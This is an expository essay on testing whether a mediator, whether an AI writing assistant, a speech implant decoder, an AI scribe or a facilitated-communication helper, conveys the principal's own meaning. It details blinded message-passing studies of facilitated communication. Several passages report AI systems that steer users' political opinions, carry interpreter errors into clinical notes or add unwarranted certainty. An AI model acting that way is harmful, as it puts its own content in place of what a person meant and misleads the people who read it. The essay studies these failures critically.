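# Testing Whether an AI Intermediary Conveys What a Person Means

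## One message, two possible authors

Many people communicate through an intermediary that rewords, completes or composes what they say, such as a human interpreter, a speech-generating device, transcription software or an email writing assistant. Hancock and colleagues named the machine version AI-mediated communication. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes it as communication in which an intelligent agent "modifies, augments or generates" messages on someone's behalf. The audience receives only the finished message and can't tell from it how much came from the person. Researchers in several fields have built tests to find out.

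In facilitated communication (FC), a helper supports the arm or hand of a person with autism or another communication disability while the person points to letters on a board. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association opposes the technique out of concern that the helper influences the messages, as Chandler, Van der Loos and colleagues (2022) note in *Brain Computer Interfaces and Communication Disabilities*.

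A speech implant can produce messages without a helper's hand. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with paralysis and severely impaired speech from amyotrophic lateral sclerosis who talks through 256 electrodes in his motor cortex. As he tries to speak, a neural network converts the electrical activity into probabilities for English speech sounds, and language models then search a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the most likely sentence. One result, "Thank you and I will have this later", reads well, but the man marked it as having one word wrong.

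Gmail's Suggested Replies feature drafts an answer to an incoming email. According to Google's help page, the draft matches the tone and style of the user's past emails and can include details from them, such as flight times or hotel booking codes. Fortune (2026) quotes Google as saying the software also picks up "what's going on in your life". The user can edit the draft before sending it, but a user in a hurry can send it without writing anything.

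The same terms apply to all of these cases. The *principal* is the person whose meaning the message should convey, such as the person at the letter board, the man with the implant or the Gmail user. The *signal* is whatever the principal supplies, whether a movement, brain activity, speech, a rough draft or an instruction. The *mediator* is the human or machine that turns the signal into the message others receive. The *prior* is what the mediator would expect the message to be before any signal arrives. A helper's prior is her idea of what the person would say, while a language model's prior comes from its training text and any context it has. *Authorship* is the question of whose choices determined the content.

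The less a person gives an AI intermediary, the more of the message tends to come from the AI. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults express political opinions as a number from 0 to 100, as bullet points and as a full paragraph. An AI model received one of the three and wrote a paragraph, which the participant could edit. Other people then rated the participant's paragraph and the AI version without knowing that AI was involved. Averaged over twenty 100-point scales, the AI version shifted readers' impressions by 10.5 points when the model had only the number, by 10.2 when it had the bullet points, and by between 4.8 and 6.0 when it had the full paragraph. A whole number from 0 to 100 carries at most 6.7 bits (one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question), so nearly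 everything else in a paragraph written from it had to come from the model's prior.

### Three things "intent" can mean

A tester has to decide which kind of meaning to test for before asking whether a message is what the principal meant. It may be the exact words the person chose, as with the man with the implant, who tried to say one particular sentence. It may be the point, such as agreeing or asking for the air conditioning, in which case any wording that gets it across will do. Or it may be what the person would endorse after thinking it over.

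Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, make a similar distinction for speech implants. A device has technical accuracy when each stage of processing, from neural activity to sound, corresponds to the stage before it. It has semantic accuracy when the output matches what the user wanted to say. They doubt that anyone can assess semantic accuracy precisely in continuous speech, because speakers mostly have "hazy" intentions. A speaker may know that she wants to disagree but find the words only as she talks, so she has no finished sentence in mind to compare with the output.

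Maslen and Rainey care most about ownership. On their account, a user owns an utterance if, on critical reflection and knowing that the device influenced it, she would endorse it as coherent with her values, desires and beliefs, or could give other reasons for endorsing it. Ownership therefore neither requires accuracy nor follows from it. If a device voiced an intrusive thought word for word, the user would rightly disown it. She might also gladly accept a sentence that the device mostly predicted, as people do when they tell a friend "you took the words out of my mouth".

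A tester can fix the words in advance. Card and colleagues put sentences on a screen and asked the man to say them, and their best decoder got 99.2% of the words right. In free conversation they had no text to compare with, so the man rated each sentence himself. They told him to be strict, even about "cat" versus "cats". He rated 53.3% of 183,060 sentences exactly right as first decoded. Including the sentences he corrected himself and those he called mostly correct raises the share to 92%. The 99.2% and the 92% can't be compared directly, because one counts words and the other counts sentences, but only the 99.2% was measured against text chosen before the decoder ran.

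The point is harder to fix, but a tester can supply one. The tester can show the principal a picture of a key, hide it from the mediator, and accept "key", "it opens the door" or any other answer that could only come from someone who saw the picture. The tester must then judge which answers count. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) make a related observation in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, that brain decoders need different tests for picking out a candidate, reconstructing the meaning and transcribing exact words, even though all three produce text. A supplied point also differs from the opinion or complaint a person would have volunteered, which no tester can know beforehand.

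A person cannot endorse a message before it exists, and the message itself may help produce the endorsement. Maslen and Rainey point out that people partly learn what they think by hearing themselves talk, so a device could in effect suggest an opinion that its user then takes for her own. Röttger and colleagues' experiment shows that endorsement can be weak evidence of what a person means. Writers were told to edit an AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to what they had written themselves in 63% of cases, and about half of those times they said it reflected their opinion better. Yet readers found the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme politically, an effect most of the writers said they did not want. In a follow-up study, warnings about such effects made no reliable difference to how often people edited or which version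 they chose.

Perhaps those writers accepted a sharper opinion in exchange for clearer, more confident prose. That would be a reasonable choice, but it wouldn't settle where the opinion came from. People may also be inconsistent about their own authorship. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* cites work by Draxler and colleagues, who found that writers feel little ownership of AI-generated text but still declare themselves its authors.

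### When the expected answer wins

Most mediators lean on a prior for a good reason, which is that signals are noisy. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine the two:

P(message | signal) ∝ P(signal | message) × P(message)

The left side is the probability of a message once the signal has arrived. The first factor on the right is the probability of that signal if the principal meant that message, and the second is the prior. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the left side is the product of the two factors, rescaled so that the probabilities of all candidate messages add up to one.

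Antonello, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?*, use this rule to work out from brain scans what story a person is hearing. A language model proposes ways to continue the text so far. A second model estimates how probable the measured brain response would be under each continuation, and the decoder keeps the best few and repeats the process. The decoder cannot choose a phrase that the language model never proposes, regardless of the measured brain response.

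*Real-time decoding of question-and-answer speech dialogue using human cortical activity* (Moses, Leonard and colleagues, 2019) provides a smaller and more transparent example. Participants heard a question and spoke an answer from a fixed list while electrodes recorded from the surface of the brain. The system first decoded the question, then used it to set the prior probabilities of the answers. The question "How is your room currently?", for instance, had five valid answers: bright, dark, hot, cold and fine. Adding this context made the decoded answers significantly more accurate for all three participants.

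By the same arithmetic, a mediator can silence a person. Suppose someone answers "yes" to 95% of a carer's questions, and the mediator knows this. Today the person means "no", and their signal is four times as probable if they mean "no" as if they mean "yes".

| Candidate | Support from signal | Prior | Product | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "no" | 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
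| "yes" | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The mediator outputs "yes", and it is working correctly, because "yes" is the more probable answer on these numbers. But if the signal never gets stronger than 4 to 1, the output will be "yes" every time. Since 95% of true answers are "yes", this channel is 95% accurate, but it conveys nothing, and it would be just as accurate with the sensor unplugged. To get a "no" through, the person would have to produce three independent signals of that strength (64 to 1 together), because two (16 to 1) raise the probability of "no" only to 0.46.

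The messages that get lost are the unexpected ones, which are often those a listener most needs, such as a refusal, an unusual name or a change of mind. The risk is greatest for people with weak signals. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026) compares heard with imagined speech in recordings of the brain's magnetic fields. Imagined speech gave weaker neural evidence, and the decoder did best on it when the language model contributed more. When the experimenters supplied the correct preceding words, the language model largely determined the ranking of candidates and the neural evidence added little.

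Part of the damage comes from reporting only the more probable answer. In the example, the carer could still learn something from a display reading "yes, 83%", because a signal favouring "yes" by the same 4 to 1 would have produced "yes, 99%". *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech implants, recommends that interfaces show their confidence in this way. It also proposes the term "co-expression" instead of "transcription" for systems that paraphrase, summarise or predict what comes next.

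### Measuring what gets through

Accuracy clearly will not do as the measure. The quantity that captures the problem is conditional mutual information:

I(message; output | what the mediator already knows)

An observer who knows everything the mediator knew before the signal arrived is still somewhat unsure what the principal means. Conditional mutual information is the average amount, in bits, by which the mediator's output reduces that uncertainty. If the mediator could have produced the same output without the principal, the observer learns nothing from it and the value is zero.

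Each answer to the carer's questions holds only about 0.29 bits of information, because the answer is "yes" 95% of the time. The mediator that always outputs "yes" is therefore right 95% of the time but conveys none of that information. A cruder mediator that ignored the prior and passed on whichever answer the signal favoured would be right only 80% of the time, assuming equally reliable signals for both answers. It would convey about 0.056 bits, about a fifth of the total, so ranking the two mediators by accuracy would put the less informative one first.

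Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026) found the same kind of reversal in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*. They imagine a user who may want to say any of 1,000 equally likely words. A system that knows 50 of them and identifies those with 100% accuracy conveys 0.28 bits per intended word, while a system that knows all 1,000 and gets half of them right conveys 3.98 bits. Their measure is also conditional, but on whether the intended word is in the system's vocabulary rather than on what the mediator knows. A system therefore gets no credit for revealing only whether the word is in its vocabulary.

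The condition matters because a mediator can look informative by repeating the context. If two of Moses and colleagues' questions, the one about the room and "When do you want me to check back on you?", were asked equally often, a fraudulent decoder could output "hot" after the first and "today" after the second without recording any answer. Someone who saw only the outputs would learn one bit about the person's replies, namely whether they concerned temperature and light or a time, but someone who had also heard the question would learn nothing. Moses and colleagues could rule this out for their system because it decoded answers significantly above chance without using the question context.

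Nobody can calculate the quantity exactly outside toy cases, because that would require listing everything the mediator knows. Tests estimate it indirectly, and many check only whether it is above zero. A tester can give the principal a fact that the mediator lacks, or remove the signal and see whether the output gets worse. Antonello and colleagues removed the signal by having their language model generate text with no brain data, and they treated its score as the chance level.

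Mutual information can miss errors too, because it measures whether the output depends on the message, and an output that depends on the message can still misstate it. A mediator that swapped every "yes" and "no" would score as high as a perfect one. So a tester also has to check the content for errors.

### Four kinds of failure

Three of the four types of failure listed here come from medical interpreting. *Interpretation inaccuracies in pain communication between Hmong patients and clinicians* explains that under US national standards, a professional interpreter should render every message without adding, omitting or substituting anything. An intermediary can also fail in a fourth way, by changing what the principal goes on to say.

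*Substitution* puts the mediator's content in place of the principal's. The "yes" that should have been "no" is a pure case, and when the mediator substitutes its own content every time, the conditional mutual information drops to zero. Milder cases change a single detail. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) staged clinic visits in Spanish and English with 20 scripted interpreter errors, then ran the recordings through two AI scribes, programs that listen to a visit and write the clinical note. In one visit, a caregiver said a child's throat itched, and the interpreter said it was burning. Both notes recorded a burning throat.

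*Omission* drops part of the message. Another caregiver reported wheezing and a cough at night, but the interpreter passed on only the cough. One scribe's note also left out the wheezing, while the other scribe recovered it, presumably from the Spanish on the recording. An omission is hard to notice from the output because what remains is true.

*Embellishment* adds something the principal did not supply, which may be a fact or only a degree of certainty. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gives the example of an AI editor that changes "roughly 1.5 percent" water to "exactly 1.5 percent". Mutual information barely changes, because a reader can still recover almost everything about the original from the output. But a true value of 1.49 percent could fit the first claim and would make the second one false. When two mediators work in sequence, an omission by the first can lead to an embellishment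 by the second. In Rabotin and colleagues' scripts, a clinician asked about black stools or bright-red blood, the interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both AI notes then recorded that the patient had denied black stools.

*Steering* happens earlier, when the mediator influences the signal itself. *I Know Hyena. Do you Know Hyena?* documents a dementia assessment in which a clinician asked whether the patient had lost interest in their looks. The interpreter turned the question into a statement, "You no longer care about your looks." The patient said no, and the interpreter translated the "no" correctly. The clinician therefore received the patient's own answer, but to a question the clinician hadn't asked.

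Writing assistants can steer in a similar way. *Reactive Writers* (2026) finds that when suggestions appear at the cursor, people stop drawing ideas from memory and start evaluating and elaborating on the suggestions. It cites earlier experiments in which biased assistants shifted both the opinions people wrote and the attitudes they held afterwards. A tester who compared such a text with its writer's views at the end of the session might well find that they agreed. To detect steering, the tester needs a record of the principal's view from before the mediator contributed anything, such as the ratings, reasons and paragraphs that Röttger and colleagues collected before any writer saw an AI draft.

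## Blinded tests of facilitated communication

Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, answered questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him for years, and Hans could apparently add, read a calendar and spell out names. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, so it seemed unlikely that his owner was secretly signaling the answers.

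Oskar Pfungst, then a psychology student, solved the puzzle by changing what the questioner knew. In some trials, the questioner held up a number card without looking at it. In others, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum that Hans had to tap. Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer and nearly always wrong when nobody did. Pfungst reported in 1907 that questioners, without realizing it, bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, then lifted their heads a little when the count reached the right number. Hans started and stopped tapping in response to these movements, so the questioner was the one doing the arithmetic.

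Facilitated communication raises the same question about whose knowledge an answer contains, and a wrong conclusion in either direction can seriously harm the people involved.

### How authorship became a legal question

Williams writes in *Falsified Incompetence and Other Lies the Positivists Told Me* that Rosemary Crossley developed facilitated communication (FC) in Australia and Douglas Biklen brought it to the United States. The premise of FC was that many people who cannot speak understand far more than they can show, because they cannot control their movements well enough to point or type alone. Baker's *Facilitated Communication* reports that in the early 1990s, thousands of people took workshops and bought equipment, and children with no language or reading skills began writing poetry and solving complex maths problems with their helpers.

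In a 1991 study of 22 FC users, Biklen and colleagues offered several kinds of evidence that the messages were authentic: unusual typing errors, phonetic spellings and turns of phrase, each person's way of moving and level of independence, and facts that the facilitator was not thought to know. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in facilitated communication*, reply that odd spellings and phrases could come from the facilitated typing itself. They agree that facts unknown to the facilitator would be important evidence, but nobody had controlled what the facilitators knew, so the reports were anecdotal.

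Baker writes that about 8% of the children typed that someone had sexually abused them, and did so only with a facilitator's help. Oman Observer's *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* describes an FC user named Wheaton, whose facilitated messages accused her father and brother. Howard Shane, a specialist in communication aids, showed Wheaton and her facilitator pictures separately, sometimes the same picture and sometimes different ones, and asked Wheaton to type what she saw. The pair named an object correctly only when the facilitator had seen it. This result cannot show whether anyone abused Wheaton, but it does show that the typed accusation was no evidence that she had made one.

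### How a message-passing test works

Shane's procedure is a *message-passing test*, in which the principal receives information that the mediator lacks and has to convey it through the mediator. Testers have varied the details, but a complete version runs like this:

1. The tester picks an item, such as a picture of a ball, that the facilitator has no way to predict.
2. The principal sees the item while a screen, closed eyes or a closed door hides it from the facilitator.
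3. The facilitator gives the usual support, and the pair spell out an answer.
4. A scorer compares the answer with the item under a rule fixed beforehand, preferably without knowing what the facilitator saw.
5. The same pair do similar trials in which both of them see the item.

A pair may fail every blind trial because the person does not know the word, dislikes the tester or cannot do the task at all. Success on open trials, where both partners see the item, shows that the pair can produce a correct answer under these conditions. If they then fail when the facilitator cannot see the item, their earlier correct answers probably depended on the facilitator's knowledge of it.

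Step 1 keeps the facilitator from passing the test by guessing from prior expectations. A facilitator who guesses among four answers will be right a quarter of the time, but one who guesses among all everyday objects will hardly ever be right. Guesses are also more likely to be right if the tester reuses items, because the facilitator can remember them. As Pfungst's work implies, nobody within sight of the pair should know the answer, including the tester. Few studies of FC have met that condition.

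In *Facilitated communication: A failure to replicate the phenomenon*, Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues (1993) tested 21 people before they used facilitated communication, when they started using it, and after 20 hours of training. In both facilitated tests, the facilitators could neither see nor hear the questions, and no participant showed unexpected literacy. Yet some facilitators had reported new abilities during the training sessions. These reports therefore did not predict how participants performed when the facilitators didn't know the questions.

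Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993), in *An experimental assessment of facilitated communication*, went further by sometimes showing the facilitator a different picture from the one the participant saw. They chose the 12 most competent FC users in an institutional autism programme, along with nine facilitators, and used pictures of familiar objects. The participants typed without help, with a facilitator who had not seen the picture, or with a facilitator who was shown a picture at the same time. A T-shaped screen let the experimenters show the two partners either the same picture or different ones. When the pictures differed, the only correct labels were for the pictures the facilitators had seen. Wheeler and colleagues concluded that the facilitators were unknowingly determining what the pairs typed.

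### Eleven pupils in Finland

Studies of selected FC users cannot rule out that the method works for others. Saloviita and colleagues therefore tested every regular user in the two schools known to use FC in a Finnish city of about 200,000 people. The 11 pupils were 7 to 15 years old and had used it for one to three years. Officials had diagnosed them with autism, Down syndrome or severe intellectual disabilities, but school staff considered six of them intellectually normal or superior because of their facilitated writing. Families and teachers agreed that FC was a reliable way for the children to communicate.

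The schools chose their most successful facilitators for the study, and the children used their usual paper keyboards. The table shows the results of the five tasks that involved facilitation.

| Task | What the facilitator saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Naming unfamiliar objects | The same object | 33 of 36 |
| Naming familiar objects | Nothing | 1 of 41 |
| Naming familiar objects | The same object | 30 of 36 |
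| Naming a picture | A different picture | 0 of 34 |
| Describing a picture | A word loosely related to it | 0 of 35 |
| Reading a word or phrase | The same text | 18 of 28 |
| Reading a word or phrase | Different text | 2 of 72 |
| Writing one's own name | No view of the keyboard | 0 of 8 |

The pairs got 81 of 100 items right when the facilitator knew the answer and could see the keyboard, and 3 of 190 otherwise. Difficulty cannot explain the difference, because the familiar objects were almost the same in the blind and open trials. Pairs in the open condition also had no trouble with a stapler and a glasses case, which the researchers had chosen as unfamiliar objects.

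Even the three successes are doubtful. One pair named a pocketknife, but the facilitator had encountered that object twice before in the testing, and the pair had just typed the same word when the child was looking at a ball. Another pair typed "boy boy yes drives" for a card reading "a boy eats", which counted as partly correct. The third pair typed "end of writing", then typed the right word, "watch", after the tester asked the child to continue. Neither child who scored in the reading task could identify any letters by pointing without help. The researchers suspect accidents, or that a facilitator briefly opened her eyes.

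In one test, children typed their own names while their facilitators closed their eyes. This required no secret information, since everyone in the room knew the names. A facilitator who only steadies an arm should not need to see the letters, but the names came out as strings such as "hareq". When the tester quietly turned the keyboard face down, two children turned it back over. The others kept tapping the blank surface, with the facilitator still guiding them.

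Two of the pupils could write short words on their own, and FC made them worse at it. One girl typed "ollo illoillo oppi" with a facilitator when she saw a picture of a teddy bear eating honey. Typing alone, with all ten fingers, she wrote the Finnish for "Teddyeats honey". She understood the picture and knew the words, so she had a message to convey, and it was lost when she typed with a facilitator.

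### What a different cue reveals

A wrong answer on a blind trial shows only that the information was not conveyed. The child may have been tired or may not have looked. In a *different-cue trial*, the tester secretly shows the child and the facilitator different things, so a wrong answer can also show whether it came from the facilitator.

In the Finnish reading task, the facilitator's word appeared in 35 of the 72 trials in which the two texts differed. Most of the other answers were nonsense. Anxiety could stop a child from spelling the word on her own card, but it doesn't explain why she would spell the word on a card she had never seen. Even if an anxious child hit on the facilitator's word by accident once in every twenty trials, which seems high, that would produce only about four matches in 72 trials.

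In the 28 trials where the child and the facilitator had read the same word, it appeared in 64% of answers, compared with 49% when only the facilitator had read it. The children's knowledge may have contributed to that gap, but with so few matching trials, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

The picture descriptions show how a facilitator's expectations fill in a message. For each picture, the facilitator saw one word that was true of it but left out the important part. When the child saw a rabbit asleep in a cage, the facilitator saw "sleeps". If the child had contributed anything, "rabbit" or "cage" might have appeared with the verb. The answers included "girl sleeps", "girl sleeps at home" and "girl sleeps in the bed and it is night", and none mentioned a rabbit or a cage. The fullest sentences came from a boy who never resisted the guidance and whom a psychologist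 had credited with superior intelligence and a photographic memory. Saloviita and colleagues suggest that his compliance made it easier for a facilitator to write down her own ideas.

In different-cue trials, the word shown to the facilitator might interfere with a message the child could otherwise have conveyed, so researchers also need to run trials in which the facilitator sees nothing. The Finnish pairs did no better on those, with one correct answer in 41, so competition from the facilitator's cue does not explain the failures.

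### What the reviews add

The International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication commissioned a review of the research before taking a position on FC. In the resulting review, *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), Schlosser and colleagues sorted the literature into controlled experiments on authorship, statistical descriptions of facilitated texts, qualitative studies and anecdotes. They counted only the experiments as evidence of who wrote the messages. They found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control" and concluded that FC has no validity.

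Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, repeated the search for the following years. They screened 134 publications and kept 18, none of which tested authorship, so the review adds no new failed tests to the record. Three were qualitative studies and 15 were commentaries, 14 of them critical. The review shows that supporters had published nothing in those four years to challenge the earlier experiments, and that researchers were still interviewing people through FC without first checking who was answering.

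Schlosser also co-wrote the 2018 review, so the two reviews are not independent. Their shared exclusion rule is easy to defend, though, because a study that analyses the vocabulary or opinions in facilitated messages has to assume who wrote them. Saloviita and colleagues reported that every controlled message-passing study since 1999 had produced evidence against FC, while every uncontrolled observational study had supported it.

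### The case against the tests

Defenders of FC object that these experiments create an artificial and threatening situation, and that nonspeaking people fail because they are anxious. The Finnish researchers designed their study with this in mind. The school's speech therapist, who knew all the children, ran the tests. Sessions resembled ordinary therapy, mostly took place in the usual room and stopped if a child or facilitator seemed uncomfortable. Instead of using screens, which Biklen's supporters had criticised as unnatural, the therapist held cards out of the facilitator's sight or asked her to close her eyes. The therapist saw no signs of test anxiety apart from some children's resistance to being guided, which staff said also happened on ordinary school days.

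The open trials are stronger evidence against the anxiety explanation than the friendly setting is. The same children working with the same therapist got most items right when the facilitator could see the items. Anxiety would explain the results only if it set in whenever the facilitator lacked the answer and lifted as soon as she had it. The therapist noticed no such change in the children's behaviour.

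Biklen also suggested that FC users have trouble finding a particular word on demand. Saloviita and colleagues accepted rough spellings and near-synonyms, and almost any relevant detail would have counted in the picture descriptions, but this leeway made no difference. Word-finding trouble also didn't stop the pairs from naming a stapler when the facilitator could see it.

Another defence is that children with dyspraxia, a difficulty in starting, controlling or stopping voluntary movements, may be unable to point without support, so a test of their unaided abilities would underestimate them. But eight of the ten children tested pointed correctly to all ten pictures on a sheet with nobody touching them, and the other two managed to point or press buttons on other occasions. Only the two who could already write could point to the right letters and numbers. The others could evidently point but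 showed no sign of knowing the alphabet.

Williams argues that a facilitator does more than steady a hand. She also helps the person regulate emotion and attention, and Williams contends that hiding the cue from her cuts her off from the shared activity and prevents her from giving this support. Williams also objects to calling users' and families' experience mere anecdote, because qualitative research is empirical too.

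In the Finnish reading task, however, the facilitator sat next to the child, supported the child's hand or wrist as usual, and opened her eyes when the writing began. The tester hid only the word from her. If her support works only when she already knows the message, FC cannot serve the purpose of a communication channel, which is to convey new information to her. The appeal to experience has a related problem when the testimony comes through FC, because accepting it as the user's own account assumes the point in dispute.

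Williams argues more convincingly that a statistical result does not settle every individual case. An untested person might pass. Saloviita and colleagues studied 11 children, whose facilitators had at most a few days of formal training. The children did not look steadily at the keyboard, and the facilitators did not consistently try to reduce their support, though guidelines from FC's proponents call for both. A defender could say that the study tested FC done badly. Saloviita and colleagues answer that studies favourable to FC have typically not documented these safeguards either.

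The study's procedure also had weaknesses. Nobody independently checked how the therapist ran the sessions, and facilitators could have peeked. But peeking would have raised the blind scores, so it cannot explain why they were so low. The researchers who scored the answers knew which trials were blind, but an outside scorer who did not know agreed with them on 99% of a sample. After hearing the results, the special school stopped using FC, while the other school kept using it.

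### Studies that report a pass

Several controlled studies did report that messages got through. The largest, by Cardinal, Hanson and Wakeham (1996), tested 43 students in ten classrooms. A student saw one randomly chosen word while the facilitator was out of the room. The facilitator then came in and asked the student to type it. After about 3,800 attempts over six weeks, the researchers concluded that some FC users could pass accurate information, and that extensive practice with the test improved results. They suggested that other studies had failed partly because their participants got too little practice.

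Williams cites Cardinal, Hanson, and Wakeham's 1996 study as proof that FC works under a fairer test. Janyce Boynton, a former facilitator who now campaigns against FC, disagrees. In *Does Cardinal, Hanson, and Wakeham’s 1996 Study Prove Authorship in FC?* (2026), she points out that the researchers gave facilitators open access to the test words, and says this refutes the claim that the facilitators were blind.

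Boynton's objection matters. A facilitator who knew the word list in advance would guess correctly more often, though the list alone would not reveal which word the student had just seen. If the list held 100 words, random guesses would produce about 38 correct answers in 3,800 attempts. More importantly, the facilitator could work out the whole word from a small hint. A student who could only reach for the first letter, or who glanced towards something related to the word, might narrow the list to a few options. The typed answer would then contain some information from the student, but far less than a correctly spelled word suggests.

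The improvement with practice is ambiguous for the same reason. Students may have grown used to the task, or facilitators may have learned the words and become better at reading small cues. Testing new words, unknown to the facilitators, at the end of the six weeks would have helped separate these explanations. Trials in which the student saw a blank card would also have helped, by showing the facilitator's rate of lucky matches.

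Weiss, Wagner and Bauman (1996) tested one boy with diagnoses of autism and intellectual disability. He heard stories while the facilitator was absent, then answered questions about them through FC. Olney (2001), in *Evidence of Literacy in Individuals Labeled with Mental Retardation*, reports that he gave specific answers, and Williams also counts the study as a success. A story gives the person more to talk about than a picture of a ball does, but the questions can give away parts of the story. To judge the boy's answers, one would need to know how many a facilitator could have guessed from the questions alone. Even a convincing result would establish authorship only for this boy.

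In Olney's experiment, nine FC users played a computer game in which they matched a word to one of four definitions by pressing A, B, C or D. For blind trials, Olney turned the monitor so that the facilitator could not see it. Four of the nine scored significantly above the 25% expected from guessing in at least one game, and their significant scores ranged from 41% to 70%.

Across all the blind games of ten or more items in Olney's results, the players got 114 of 259 items right, or 44%. Luck is very unlikely to explain that total, even though players could attempt several games. Information about the screen was almost certainly reaching the keyboard.

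It is less clear who supplied the correct answers. Olney sat beside the players with a view of the screen and acknowledges that the test was not double-blind. Olney thought accidental cueing was unlikely but "not impossible", and Pfungst had to rule out the same possibility with Hans. Players could also stop whenever they wanted, and games with fewer than ten items did not count, so the scores could be inflated if players tended to quit when they were doing badly. When the four successful players each tried ten items without physical support, they got only 9 of 40 right, about what guessing would give. Five of those nine came from one man, Gary, whose records already noted some ability to read words.

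A supporter would say that the others needed physical support to show what they knew, while a critic would say that without a facilitator nobody was there to respond to Olney's cues. Deciding between them would require repeating the experiment with only the player able to see the screen. Olney called the evidence for literacy "circumscribed" and did not claim it was unequivocal. Schlosser and colleagues included this study in their evidence in 2014 and still found facilitator control. Olney's paper does, however, complicate Saloviita and colleagues' claim that every controlled study since 1999 had produced evidence against FC.

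The two sides disagree about which studies FC passed. Williams lists a 2001 study by Emerson, Grayson and Griffiths among those in which practice and a continuing bond between the partners raised success rates. According to Saloviita and colleagues, the study's controlled trials counted against FC, and its support for the method was based on uncontrolled clinical experience.

### Letter boards without touch

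Since about 2000, newer methods have replaced FC for many families. Soma Mukhopadhyay, whose son Tito is autistic, devised the Rapid Prompting Method and brought it to the United States in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *MAHA's Treatments for Autism* (2026). Elizabeth Vosseller, a speech pathologist, later launched the very similar Spelling to Communicate. In both, a partner holds up a letter board and gives encouragement and verbal prompts while the person points to letters. Practitioners say these methods have nothing to do with FC because they do not rely on touch.

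Hans's questioners showed that influence doesn't require touch. A partner who holds the board can shift it a little towards a finger, prompt at a revealing moment, or decide when a word is finished and which stray letters to ignore. KFF Health News watched a 17-year-old, Noah Simmons, spell messages on a board his mother held. He seemed to be in control, but he often got lost when she stopped prompting him or holding the board. She acknowledged that whoever holds a board could steer the words, and said that he could type independently for short periods. These observations don't establish who wrote a particular message, since someone who writes his own messages but depends on encouragement might also falter without it.

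The podcast *The Telepathy Tapes* came close to running a different-cue trial by accident. KFF Health News reports that its host showed spellers and their partners different things, and the spellers typed what their partners had seen. The podcast presented this as evidence of telepathy. Wheeler and colleagues got the same result with FC and concluded that the facilitators were writing the messages. Influence from the person holding the board explains the podcast's result without telepathy.

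The newer methods have almost never been properly tested. In *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*, Schlosser, Shane and colleagues (2026) looked for studies whose design could show who wrote the messages, and found none. Their search turned up 5,856 publications that mentioned rapid prompting or its variants, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* (2026). A 2017 search found 108 publications and no suitable test. The lack of suitable studies doesn't show that the methods fail, but Schlosser and colleagues recommend that people stop using them until independent studies validate them, because they resemble FC so closely.

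A journal planned to publish a message-passing study in 2018, but the mother who had acted as her son's facilitator withdrew her consent, saying the paper would identify her. The researchers had run blinded and open trials and found no evidence of authentic communication, according to the abstract on a preprint server. The study covered only one pair, so it is weak evidence on its own. Mukhopadhyay and Vosseller have both declined to have their methods tested this way.

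Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia who studies spellers, considers the review's criteria too narrow because they leave out eye tracking, movement analysis and writing style. The Jaswal Lab's *Video Abstract, Summary and FAQs* also argues that message-passing tests may not suit nonspeaking autistic people. *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing*, a January 2026 commentary by Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues, called for more research, but not for further message-passing studies. David Amaral, the journal editor who invited the commentary, thinks some autistic people may benefit from assisted spelling, particularly those who go on to spell independently. He told The Transmitter that message passing is a "very reasonable strategy" if a study includes enough people to show whether assisted spelling works for some of them and not others.

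Amaral's proposal would address Williams's point about individuals better than another average would. It also fits with what Jaswal told KFF Health News, that he had seen spellers type independently, though only a handful of the couple of hundred he had met. When someone types alone, with nobody holding the board or prompting, there is little question of a partner's influence. But this does not show who wrote that person's earlier messages, which were produced with a partner.

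### The US dispute in 2026

In January 2026 the US health department named 21 new members to the Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee, a federal advisory panel (HHS, *Secretary Kennedy Appoints New Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee*, 2026). One of them, Elizabeth Bonker, spells on a keyboard that her mother holds and wants the government to pay for training in assisted spelling. Another new member also communicates by spelling, and three more said at the panel's first public session in April that their adult children were learning to do so.

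Opponents also organised. In June the National Autism Center (2026) described the newer methods as discredited forms of FC under new names. In New York, state senator Patricia Fahy amended a disability rights bill so that it would limit payments to "verified" communication methods, and supporters of spelling protested angrily.

In its draft plan of 17 July, the federal panel sought to protect access in public programmes to letter-based communication with a trained partner, though it did not name FC or its successors. The panel wrote that a lack of controlled studies should not count as proof that a method is ineffective, and that individual experience could justify continued access. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA) objected in its *Comments on the IACC Strategic Plan, 2026–2028* (2026) that the controlled research already existed, "most recently published in July 2026",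 and had failed to show that the facilitated person was the author.

Each side is right about a different method. For FC with physical support, most controlled experiments indicate that the facilitator produces the messages. For the letter-board methods, the draft is right that evidence is missing, and the July 2026 paper that ASHA cites is the empty review by Schlosser and colleagues, which contains no trials. But missing evidence does not justify treating a spelled message as the speller's own, particularly when the obvious test is easy to run and the methods' founders have declined it.

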